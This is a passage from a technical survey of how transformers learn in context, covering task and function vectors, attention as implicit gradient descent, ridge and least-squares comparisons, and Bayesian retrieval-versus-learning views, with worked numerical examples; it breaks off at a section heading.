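Hendel and colleagues tested whether such a vector still affects a model's output when the prompt contains real demonstrations of a different task. With demonstrations of "next letter" and the inserted vector for "convert to uppercase", the model gave the uppercase letter in 77 percent of cases. With demonstrations of the past tense and the vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form in 95 percent.

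They also converted the vectors into words with the model's output layer. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for French-to-English translation gave high probability to "English" and "translate", though neither word appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the same procedure produced mostly fragments and common words such as "in" and "and", so the vectors are not readable in every model.

### Function vectors and the heads that carry them

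Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry the task information. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on few-shot prompts that it answers correctly, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. For each task, average the outputs of each head over the prompts.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled labels, where no rule connects the inputs to the outputs.
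3. During this run, replace the output of one head with its average from the first step and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Repeat this for every head and average over tasks.
4. Add together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector for the task.
5. Add the function vector to the activation at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

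Todd and colleagues used the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest version of Llama 2. These heads attended mostly to the outputs in the demonstrations. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations with vector |
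|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, but Todd and colleagues report similar results for all queries. Accuracy starts higher on the shuffled prompts partly because a model can guess some tasks from the inputs and the set of labels even when the pairs are wrong. With the vector and no demonstrations, accuracy on 34 other tasks was 46.1 percent for GPT-J and 74.2 percent for Llama 2.

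The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When asked what a word means, GPT-J almost never replied with an antonym, but adding the antonym vector made it do so in 55.2 percent of cases. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that a vector triggers computations in the layers that follow rather than performing the task itself.

A fixed shift in meaning could not turn every word into its antonym. If adding a vector v to "hot" gave "cold", and adding the same v to "cold" gave "hot", then v would have to be zero. The model must therefore process the two words differently after the insertion, and because the second prompt has no demonstrations, the ability to do so must be in the weights.

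Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector is only a list of likely outputs. For most tasks, converting the vector into words does give typical outputs, such as city names for capitals. They therefore built new vectors that matched only the top 100 words of the originals. With the new vectors, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 48.2 to 4.8 percent on antonyms and from 83.2 to 58.1 percent on capitals, so information about the kind of output accounts for much of the effect on capitals.

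### Whether a vector is evidence of retrieval

Some retrieval is certain for capitals even without these experiments. Demonstrations that pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo don't contain the capital of Kenya, so the model must have stored it. The vector experiments show that a small, portable signal is enough to make the model use such knowledge.

A model may have to learn to identify which knowledge to retrieve separately from learning the knowledge itself. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a model learned facts in pretraining through explicit grammatical cues. Task vectors for the attribute shared by the demonstrations emerged with finetuning and let the model infer which attribute to recall.

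But a task vector does not necessarily indicate a stored skill. Suppose a transformer fitted the earlier one-weight model to its demonstrations and kept the result, w = 2, in an activation. If its weights could multiply an input by whatever number that activation contained, copying the activation into another prompt would make the network double its input there. The transformer would pass Hendel and colleagues' test without having stored a skill of doubling. Hendel and colleagues themselves describe the early layers as a "learning algorithm" and the vector as the parameters of the function it learns.

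Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found something close to this in small transformers trained from scratch. Each prompt used a newly drawn linear rule with six weights, so the networks could not have stored each rule in advance. When the researchers extracted a vector from the demonstrations and inserted it into a prompt with only a query, a three-layer network had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. However, the rules were clustered around six typical ones, so part of the improvement may come from identifying the cluster.

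The task vectors appeared only when the training prompts had a particular format, and in deeper networks the task information was spread over several layers. A network may therefore represent a task even if researchers find no strong task vector in it.

Gibson and colleagues report that the same kind of attention head can support both retrieving stored tasks and handling new ones. In networks trained on few Markov chains, the head's task vector only identified a stored chain, even when it had room for a complete table of transition probabilities. When networks were trained on more chains and the vector had enough room, they could also handle new chains.

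Task vectors also fit the optimization view, because they can arise in a network that learns in context by gradient descent. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analyzed transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention, trained on random regression problems. They showed that the networks could solve these problems with a variant of gradient descent while forming weighted sums of the demonstrations at the arrows. Those sums worked as task vectors when inserted into prompts without demonstrations.

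The language-model experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because their tasks involve capitals, verb forms and common translations, which a model would know from pretraining. A more informative experiment would extract a vector for an arbitrary mapping that the model had never seen. If the vector made the model apply the mapping in new prompts, it would have to contain the mapping or enough information to reconstruct it.

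Todd and colleagues combined familiar tasks in a way the simplest form of the retrieval view does not predict. They took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. In GPT-J, the result named the capital of the last country with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 32 percent for an ordinary ten-example prompt. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, reaching 6 percent accuracy compared with 45 percent for the ordinary prompt. When the arithmetic works, the model is combining two separable parts, choosing an item and transforming it, and neither has to come from a stored skill for the whole task.

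### Tasks that need more than one vector

Dong and colleagues conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, made by averaging the real ones. In their simplified network, one demonstration with input a and output b gives the estimate W = baᵀ for the matrix that turns inputs into outputs. This matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of b.

This limits what a single vector can do. Suppose a task sends x to y and y back to x. Both outputs must be multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix to y gives c²x, which must equal x. So c is 1 or −1, and the only possible tasks of this kind are copying the input and reversing its sign.

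Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, using ten demonstrations. In the two-way tasks, the demonstrations and queries went in both directions.

| Task | Few-shot prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% |
| Uppercase to lowercase | 100% | 99% |
| Switch case, either direction | 100% | 55% |
| Singular to plural and back | 76% | 51% |
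| Present to past tense and back | 52% | 33% |
| Copy the letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

The vector for switching case usually produced the right letter, but with its case almost random. This is the clearest evidence, because the model could switch case perfectly from the prompt. Even with the few-shot prompt, the model had trouble changing tenses in both directions, so the vector's failure there is weaker evidence. Copying and antonyms worked, as the theory predicts if an antonym is roughly the negative of a word. The proof concerns linear attention, so it doesn't establish that a language model has the same limit for the same reason.

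An inserted vector also seems to help a language model more than one ordinary demonstration does. On LLaMA 13B, a vector without demonstrations gave 85.2 percent accuracy on linguistic tasks, while one demonstration gave 56.2 percent. This is compatible with the conjecture if the average of ten demonstrations is more useful than a typical one. In a prompt with four demonstrations, inserting a different vector at every arrow raised accuracy on two-way tasks to 72.5 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for a single vector and 67.2 percent for none.

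Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 tasks, far more than earlier studies. They found that how well task vectors worked varied considerably with the type of task, and that complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) proposes replacing the single vector with an operation that both scales and adds to the output of each attention head. The effect can then depend on the query, as it must for switching case. If language models work like this, a prompt does not simply select one skill before the model processes the query.

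Changing the prompt format can also change the function vector for the same task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, such as antonyms, the vectors from the two formats were nearly orthogonal. Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors worked across 20 prompt templates, but those templates differed only in their prefixes and separators.

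Opiełka and colleagues then inserted antonym vectors into a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French. The query was "salty", and without an inserted vector Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2 percent. A vector from open-ended English prompts raised that probability by 56 percentage points. A vector from French prompts instead made the model favor the beginnings of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vectors therefore specified the language or format of the answer as well as the antonym relation.

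Opiełka and colleagues also found a more abstract signal by searching for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same. A vector from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format it came from. The heads were almost entirely different from those that carry function vectors, and their vectors had weaker but more consistent effects across the experiments. A model can therefore contain an abstract representation of antonymy without mainly relying on it to answer a few-shot prompt. If demonstrations do retrieve a stored skill, that skill may be as narrow as "give the antonym in French".

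### What retrieval leaves open about evidence

Some researchers combine the retrieval and Bayesian views. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes retrieval as updating an implicit posterior over the training tasks, and contrasts it with solving tasks outside that set. The two views still differ. Demonstrations could select a skill stored in the weights, as the retrieval view claims, even if the model weighed the evidence incorrectly. The Bayesian view describes how much each demonstration should change the prediction, but not where or in what form the network stores its tasks.

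In the earlier example with ordinary and swapped labels, a Bayesian model averages the two tasks' predictions and gives a swapped label a probability of 0.38 after one swapped demonstration and 0.58 after two. A model that always retrieved the likelier task would give 0.20 and then 0.80, because it would switch from one task to the other. Another model might use the task whose format best matched the prompt, regardless of how common each task was in pretraining. All three would use skills they already had, but only the first would be Bayesian. A Bayesian model with a prior over all linear rules could also settle on a rule that no training example had used, which is not retrieval in the ordinary sense.

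Task vectors may help show which kind of selection a network performs. Gibson and colleagues trained simple decoders on the task vectors of a small transformer. The results suggest that the vectors this network used to select a task encoded the posterior over the stored chains, which is how likely each chain was, and not the chains' transition probabilities.

The evidence from language models is less direct. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports that the function vector is approximately the sum of small "task signals", one from each demonstration, and that clear examples receive more weight than ambiguous ones. This resembles Bayesian inference, where the logarithms of the likelihoods add up if demonstrations are independent, and an ambiguous example barely changes the odds between two tasks. But a rough average that favored clear examples would also fit this description. Telling the two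 apart would require checking whether each contribution has the size that Bayes' rule predicts.

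## The view that the model optimizes an in-context loss

Some prompts follow a rule that no network could have stored, such as a linear function with freshly drawn weights. According to the optimization view, a transformer handles such a prompt by fitting a small model to reduce the in-context loss. This view starts from the mathematical result that a simplified form of attention can do the same arithmetic as a gradient step.

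### One attention layer as one gradient step

Take the earlier demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, with the model y = wx and w starting at 0. Let the in-context loss be half the sum of the squared errors, which is ½(2² + 4²) = 10. Its gradient at w = 0 is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. A gradient step of size 0.1 therefore moves w to 1, and the prediction for x = 3 becomes 3. (The earlier example used half the mean of the squared errors, so the same move took a learning rate of 0.2.)

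An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a key vector there with a query vector at the current position, then adds up value vectors in proportion to the scores. In linear attention, the score is just the product of key and query. If the demonstration inputs serve as keys, the outputs as values and the new input 3 as the query, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Scaled by 0.1, the head's output is

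0.1 (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

Both calculations multiply the same three numbers for each demonstration: its output, its input and the new input. Gradient descent multiplies outputs by inputs first, and attention multiplies inputs by the new input first. With vectors and a starting matrix W₀, the general form is

(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + η Σ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

where η is the step size and yᵢ − W₀xᵢ is the current error on demonstration i. Von Oswald and colleagues proved in 2022 that a single linear attention head can have weights that carry out this calculation. The key and query matrices pick out the inputs, the value matrix computes the errors, and a last matrix applies the step size. Their construction requires each token to contain both the input and the output of a demonstration.

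The head also updates the demonstrations, subtracting from each output the part that the step accounts for. In the example, the outputs 2 and 4 become remaining errors of 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind then takes a second gradient step.

| Layers | Implied w | Remaining errors | In-context loss | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
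| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.63 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 5.25 |

The network changes the data instead of storing w in any activation, and an observer can infer the implied w from those changes.

Language models use softmax attention, which converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 3 and 6 would become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the head would return 3.9, although the right answer is 6. Before any rescaling, the head can only return a weighted average of 2 and 4. The exact identity therefore holds for linear attention, and only experiments can show how closely a trained softmax network approximates it.

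### Whether training finds these weights

In their simplest experiment, von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on regression problems with ten inputs per demonstration. They compared it with a layer that had the constructed weights and the best step size. On 10,000 new problems, the two layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions.

Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so they ran three more tests. First, they averaged the trained and constructed weights, after correcting for a difference in scale, and the resulting layer worked as well as either. Second, they changed the range of the inputs, and both layers got worse in the same way, as a gradient step should when its step size suits a narrower range. Third, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, though they had applied it only once in training. With a damping factor of 0.75, the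 loss kept falling just as it did for repeated gradient steps. This result is especially informative because training never rewarded the layer for improving its own output.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, but Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at every layer. Gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because a step small enough for the first direction makes little progress in the second. GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. With a separate step size and shrinkage for each layer, it agreed almost perfectly with a five-layer network. But averaging that network's trained weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the evidence that the network runs this algorithm is weaker than for one layer.

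The match also became looser as the networks became more like ordinary transformers. Softmax attention and layer normalization, which rescales activations, reduced the agreement. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. Von Oswald and colleagues found that its first layer copied each output into the token of its input, leaving only the second layer for in-context learning. They could not train this network with linear attention in the first layer.

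*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also analyzes mathematically whether training leads to such algorithms, not just whether suitable weights exist. According to *Context Collapse*, the optimal transformer of the simplified kind analyzed takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which allows a different step size in each direction. This doesn't show that training reaches that optimum or that a larger network has the same one.

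### Ridge regression, least squares and second-order methods

Even for regression, gradient descent is one of several candidate algorithms. Least squares finds the weights with the smallest total squared error, and ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. In the example, least squares divides the sum of inputs times outputs, 10, by the sum of squared inputs, 5, and gets w = 2. Ridge regression with a penalty of 5 divides 10 by 5 + 5 and gets w = 1, the same result as the gradient step. With a third demonstration, (3, 6), all three results differ. The gradient step overshoots to 2.8, ridge regression gives 1.47, and least squares still gives 2.

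Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, used such differences to identify the algorithm that best described trained transformers. Their networks had softmax attention and feedforward layers. They trained their main network, which had 16 layers, on sequences of 40 demonstrations and compared its predictions with those of several textbook methods, including nearest neighbors, which predicts from the most similar earlier inputs.

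On noiseless problems with eight inputs, the 16-layer network's predictions agreed closely with those of least squares, and much less with those of one gradient step or one pass of gradient descent through the demonstrations. With fewer than eight demonstrations, many rules fit the data perfectly, and the network's predictions matched the rule with the smallest weights, which is the conventional least-squares solution.

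The best-fitting algorithm changed with depth. One gradient step matched single-layer networks most closely, though still poorly. Ridge regression best fitted networks with two to four layers, and least squares best fitted those with eight or more. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, the network behaved like ridge regression with a penalty that rose with the noise, and the best-fitting penalty was also the Bayes-optimal one.

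Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results with probes, which are small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. The probes could recover the sum of inputs times outputs from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12, the order in which standard algorithms would compute them. When every training problem had used the same rule, so the network did not need to learn in context, the probes were significantly worse at recovering the sum. But the successful probes had to be nonlinear, whereas the quantities appear in a simple linear form in the theoretical constructions. A network may also contain a quantity without using it, and they describe their probing evidence as preliminary.

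*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Second-order methods use curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. In the example, the curvature is 5, and dividing the gradient of −10 by it gives the exact step to w = 2. With many inputs, this division becomes a matrix inversion, which can itself take several steps. The two kinds of method differ in how fast they reduce the error. Near the solution, each gradient step removes a fixed share of it, while a second-order method speeds up from step to step.

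GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A network that used either method would still reduce an in-context loss. The choice of method matters more for predicting the network's errors, for example when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

Most of this work concerns numerical outputs, but the answer to many few-shot prompts is a category. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the product of two inputs with a more general measure of their similarity.

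### Next-token training on dynamical systems

In their 2023 experiments on next-token prediction, von Oswald and colleagues used dynamical systems in which each state is the previous state multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. Each sequence had a new random matrix, so a network could not do well by memorizing one. In harder versions, the network received only part of each state, or the system transformed the state nonlinearly before the multiplication.

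The hypothesized in-context loss at time t is

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ′₊₁ − Φsₜ′‖²

where Φ is the current estimate of the matrix, s is a state, and the sum covers all transitions so far. Each pair of neighboring states acts as a demonstration, although nothing marks it as one.

To use these pairs, the network has to combine two neighboring states in one token. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the first layer learned to do this. A linear probe on the layer's output at position 50 could recover the state at position 49 almost perfectly. When the network received only part of each state, the probe could recover states as far back as position 46. This fits the theory, because several partial observations can make up for the missing information.

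When von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, the error rose at first and then fell as demonstrations accumulated. The binding of tokens explains the initial rise, because a network that binds all neighboring tokens also pairs the output of one demonstration with the input of the next. For example, the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) form the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, which adds the false pair 2 → 2, and least squares on all three pairs gives w = 1.56 instead of 2. A least-squares model trained on the same overlapping pairs showed the same initial rise, and putting a specially trained separator token between demonstrations reduced the networks' errors. Language models show a similar early rise, but this experiment cannot show that it has the same cause.

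The algorithm was clearest in a single layer of linear attention that received the states already paired. Its weights almost exactly matched the one-step construction with a learned starting estimate. In six-layer linear networks, 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200 weights with almost no loss of accuracy. These numbers were hard to interpret, so von Oswald and colleagues used probes. A linear probe recovered the next state better from each successive layer, as expected if the network gradually improves an estimate. Probes also showed that the network increasingly adjusted its inputs for curvature.

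The same held for standard transformers with softmax attention. As the sequence grew longer, the error of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues had chosen the algorithm's step sizes to get the best performance rather than to match the networks, which makes the agreement more impressive.

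In some experiments, they replaced one softmax attention layer at a time in a seven-layer transformer with a linear layer trained to imitate it. If the states had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first made little difference. Replacing the first layer hurt performance, as expected if that layer copies tokens, which softmax attention does well.

This counts against a rival explanation based on induction heads, which are attention circuits that find similar earlier inputs and copy what followed them. This matching relies on softmax to single out the best match, and its error grows quickly with the number of dimensions. But replacing layers tests only whether linear attention is sufficient. It doesn't change the network's estimate partway through to see how that affects the remaining layers.

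### A layer that solves the problem directly

If transformers need many layers to approximate least squares, a single layer that computes it directly should do the same job. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer, the mesa-layer. It finds the ridge-regression solution for all the keys and values so far, then applies it to the query. With a negligible penalty, it would find w = 2 in the example immediately.

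One mesa-layer had a lower error than six layers of linear attention. A two-layer network, with softmax attention followed by a mesa-layer, performed best on all three types of system, and ordinary transformers approached its performance as they became deeper. The theory predicts this, but an optimal method would do well on these problems whatever algorithm an ordinary transformer used, so the match in errors from layer to layer is better evidence about ordinary transformers.

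*MesaNet* (2025) applied the idea to language models. On benchmarks that require recalling information from the prompt, its networks ranked first or second on average in every setting tested. These networks optimize an in-context loss because engineers built the optimization into the architecture. Their success shows that in-context optimization can be useful for text, but not that training produces it in a standard transformer.

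### In-context learning as implicit finetuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, took the argument to models trained on ordinary text. They approximated attention by dropping the softmax and split its output into two parts. One comes from the query text, and the other adds up a contribution from every demonstration token:

output = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

Here q is the query vector, k and v are the keys and values of the demonstration tokens, and W₀ stands for the effect of the query text alone. The sum has the same form as a weight update, so Dai and colleagues described the values as "meta-gradients" and in-context learning as implicit finetuning.

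The derivation alone cannot show whether the loss measures error on the task in the prompt. In the regression construction, the values are errors on the demonstrations, so adding them up improves the fit. In a language model, the values could be anything. If the head in the earlier example had values of 5 and −1 instead of 2 and 4, its output would still equal a gradient step, but one that fits the targets 5 and −1. In this sense, any linear attention layer takes a gradient step on some loss.

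Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual finetuning in two GPT models, using six classification datasets and up to 32 demonstrations. They finetuned only the key and value matrices, training once on each of the demonstrations in the order they appeared in the prompt. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Measure | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters | Random comparison |
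|---|---|---|---|
| Answers corrected by finetuning that in-context learning also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | not given |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 |

The overlap in answers looks high partly because in-context learning was more accurate. On SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences, the smaller model scored 70.5 percent without demonstrations, 73.9 percent after finetuning and 92.7 percent with demonstrations in the prompt. In-context learning must therefore have corrected at least three quarters of the original mistakes, whether or not it works like finetuning. The other two similarities are clearly above chance but far from 1, the value for identical changes.

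*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) raises the more serious objection that untrained models reach such similarity scores too. Untrained models have not acquired a learning algorithm, so the scores may reflect the architecture or the way the measure works. Random updates are therefore too weak a comparison.

As further support, Dai and colleagues added momentum, a standard improvement to gradient descent, to attention. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six few-shot tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. But their version of momentum also gives more weight to recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models, so the gain could have occurred even if attention is not gradient descent.

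### Unrealistic weights and the order of demonstrations

Shen and colleagues criticized both the constructions and the comparison with finetuning. With the vector size of LLaMA-7B, the 2022 construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99 percent of their entries equal to zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. The construction also divides the step size by the number of demonstrations. Shen and colleagues pointed out that it does not explain how a model would obtain this number, and that the result is infinite when there are no demonstrations.

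The objection about zeros is weaker than the percentage suggests. Von Oswald and colleagues noted that their weights are not unique and that only certain products of the matrices matter. Expressing the same vectors in rotated coordinates would also fill in many of the zeros without changing what linear attention computes. The objection about step size is harder to answer for language models, which must handle prompts of any length. In the regression experiments, the number of demonstrations was usually fixed, so a network could learn one suitable step size.

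Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J through part of its training and found that its few-shot accuracy on news classification barely changed while its weights kept changing. They conclude that in-context learning must be possible with a family of weights, so a proof for one particular setting of the weights is not enough.

Shen and colleagues' most direct argument is that in-context learning is sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, whereas gradient descent on all of them at once is not, because it adds up their contributions. They gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders and found that its predictions depended on the order, much as earlier studies had reported. Equivalent algorithms must be equally sensitive to order, so in-context learning in this model cannot be exact gradient descent on the whole set.

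Sensitivity to the order of demonstrations does not rule out every gradient-based algorithm. The result of finetuning on one demonstration at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, can depend on the order. The output of several layers of gradient-like attention in a language model can too, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the model updates the first demonstration's remaining error without using the later demonstrations. Von Oswald and colleagues noted in 2023 that stacking their one-step layers under this restriction gives a biased form of gradient descent, which they expected to be slower.

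Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with finetuning of the whole model and of selected parts. The two methods changed the model's output distribution differently, and their relative performance varied with the dataset, the model and the number of demonstrations. This is strong evidence against treating few-shot prompting as equivalent to finetuning, but weaker evidence against the view that the network fits a small model in its activations, because fitting such a model need not resemble changing the network's weights.

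### Implicit weight updates

*Learning without training* (2025) revived the idea of implicit updates in a form that does not require linear attention. The feedforward network that follows an attention layer begins by multiplying the attention output by a weight matrix W. Suppose attention passes on the vector a when the model sees only the query, and a + Δa when demonstrations precede it. The same result would come from keeping a and changing the weights:

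W(a + Δa) = (W + ΔW)a, with ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers, if W is 4 and the demonstrations change a from 2 to 3, the output is 4 × 3 = 12. A weight of 6 would have given the same output with the original a, since 6 × 2 = 12, so the demonstrations act as if they had raised the weight by 2. With vectors, the implied change to W is a matrix of rank one.

In a simplified linear setting, *Learning without training* proves the stronger result that the implied update equals one gradient step on the squared error over all the demonstrations. Each demonstration contributes a partial update relative to the same starting weights, and these sum to the full update. The fixed weights turn each demonstration into its prediction error, and attention multiplies that error by the similarity between the inputs, much as in the 2022 construction.

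Outside that setting, the identity redescribes attention and is not evidence of optimization. It holds for any change in the attention output (as long as a is not zero), even if random words in the prompt caused the change or the network is untrained. ΔW need not reduce the error on the demonstrations. To show that ΔW reduces this error, researchers would have to measure the error with the implied weights.

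*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to every position in the sequence and to later blocks, including those with layer normalization. Each position has its own rank-one update, whereas finetuning produces one set of weights that the model uses for every input. Because the extended identity covers a wider range of networks, it provides less evidence about what any one of them has learned.

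### A test that separates optimization from redescription

The evidence would be stronger if researchers found an internal estimate of the rule that improves from layer to layer and responds to interventions as the proposed algorithm predicts. In the three-layer example, the implied w is 1 after the first layer. If a researcher edits the activations so that they imply w = 3, the remaining errors become −1 and −2 and the prediction becomes 9. The next gradient step should then move w down to 2.5 and the prediction to 7.5. A layer that had only learned to add 0.5 to w, which is the right change in the unedited run, would instead move w to 3.5.

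A single layer of linear attention does not meet this standard, even if its weights match a gradient step exactly, because no later layer can refine its estimate. Applying that layer repeatedly comes closest to meeting it, since the layer responded correctly to its own earlier output. For deeper networks, the probes and the layer-by-layer errors support gradual refinement, but replacing attention layers did not test how the network corrects a wrong estimate.

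The test is harder to apply to language models, because researchers would first have to find the estimate and specify the loss. The task-vector experiments of Hendel and colleagues are similar to this test. When they inserted the vector for a conflicting task at an intermediate layer, the model mostly followed the vector rather than the demonstrations. If the later layers had still been reducing the error on the demonstrations, they should have moved the answer back toward the demonstrated task. Any fitting in that model had probably finished by then, so researchers would have to edit the estimate earlier and look for the correction in the layers before the insertion point.

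## Where the three views coincide and where they part

Fitting a small model to the demonstrations can be the same calculation as inferring a latent task from them. Suppose the demonstrations are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), and each output is w times the input plus random noise with a variance of 1. Before any demonstration, w has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each w by the likelihood of the demonstrations. The negative logarithm of this product, without the constants, is

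½ [(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)²] + ½ w²

The part in brackets is the squared error on the demonstrations, and the last term is a ridge penalty of 1 that comes from the prior. The most probable w is therefore the ridge solution, 10 / (5 + 1) = 1.67. The posterior is also a bell curve, so its mean is the same number. Gradient descent on this loss with a step size of 0.1 takes w from 0 to 1, then to 1.4 and 1.56, and approaches 1.67.

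In general, ridge regression matches Bayesian inference when its penalty equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance. This is why Akyürek and colleagues could describe the same network as doing ridge regression and as Bayes-optimal. Even an unfinished optimization can match exact inference. In the earlier example, one gradient step gave the same result as a ridge penalty of 5, which corresponds to a prior variance of 0.2.

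Unlike the ridge solution, the posterior also includes a measure of uncertainty. Here w has a posterior variance of 1/6, so for an input of 3 the posterior predictive is a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a variance of 2.5. Ridge regression alone gives only the mean of 5. A network trained to minimize squared error needs only the mean, so its predictions cannot show whether it represents uncertainty. A language model has to output probabilities, so the variance matters too.

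### A prior with only two tasks

The bell curve can be replaced with two stored tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, each with a prior probability of 0.5. A demonstration with input x and output y then adds 2xy to the log odds of w = 1. After the first demonstration, (1, 2), the posterior probability of w = 1 is 0.982. After the second, (2, 4), the probability of w = −1 is about two in a billion.

Suppose a predictor's prior allows only two tasks, y = wx with w = 1 or w = −1, and the demonstrations follow w = 2. More demonstrations make the predictor more confident in w = 1, because 1 is closer to 2 than −1 is. For an input of 3, it predicts 3 instead of 6, however long the prompt gets. Retrieval is thus inference with a discrete prior, provided that the network weighs the evidence correctly, and fitting is inference with a broad prior.

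*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares trained transformers with a memorizing predictor, which has a discrete prior over the tasks seen in training, and a generalizing predictor, which has a continuous prior over the distribution those tasks came from. In the linear regression setting, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression. In another setting, the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn. The memorizing predictor averages over the urns seen in training, while the generalizing predictor uses the frequencies of the balls drawn so far, adjusted by the prior.

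In all three settings, the transformers' predictions were close to one predictor or the other, depending on the number of training tasks and the length of training. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly using a weighted average of the two predictors with three fitted parameters. They didn't examine the networks' internal weights, so their result describes what the networks computed without showing how they computed it.

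### Stored tasks that can shift

A single prior can produce both behaviors. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee use a Gaussian mixture as the prior. This is a sum of bell curves, each representing a group of similar tasks. They prove that demonstrations change this prior by re-weighting the groups and shifting the center of each group toward the rule that fits the demonstrations.

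Suppose there are two equally likely groups, centered on w = 1 and w = −1, each with a variance of 0.05. With a noise variance of 1, a group centered on c moves to

(20c + Σ xy) / (20 + Σ x²)

where the sums cover the demonstrations. After (1, 2) and (2, 4), the centers are at 1.2 and −0.4, and the second group has a weight of about one in ten million. The table compares the estimates of w under the three priors. In the longer prompts, the same two demonstrations repeat.

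| Demonstrations | One broad prior | Two stored tasks | Two groups of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 |

With two groups, the estimate jumps to about 1 and then moves slowly toward 2. Lin and Lee call the mode task retrieval when re-weighting has the larger effect on the prediction, and task learning when shifting does. The same formula covers both modes, so the predictor does not switch between mechanisms. With very narrow groups, the formula reduces to the two stored tasks, and with a single group it becomes ridge regression toward that group's center. In their simulations with six inputs, the Bayesian predictor and ridge regression with a tiny penalty performed almost equally well when the groups were broad. With narrow groups, the Bayesian predictor did better on short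 prompts.

### When demonstrations retrieve the wrong task

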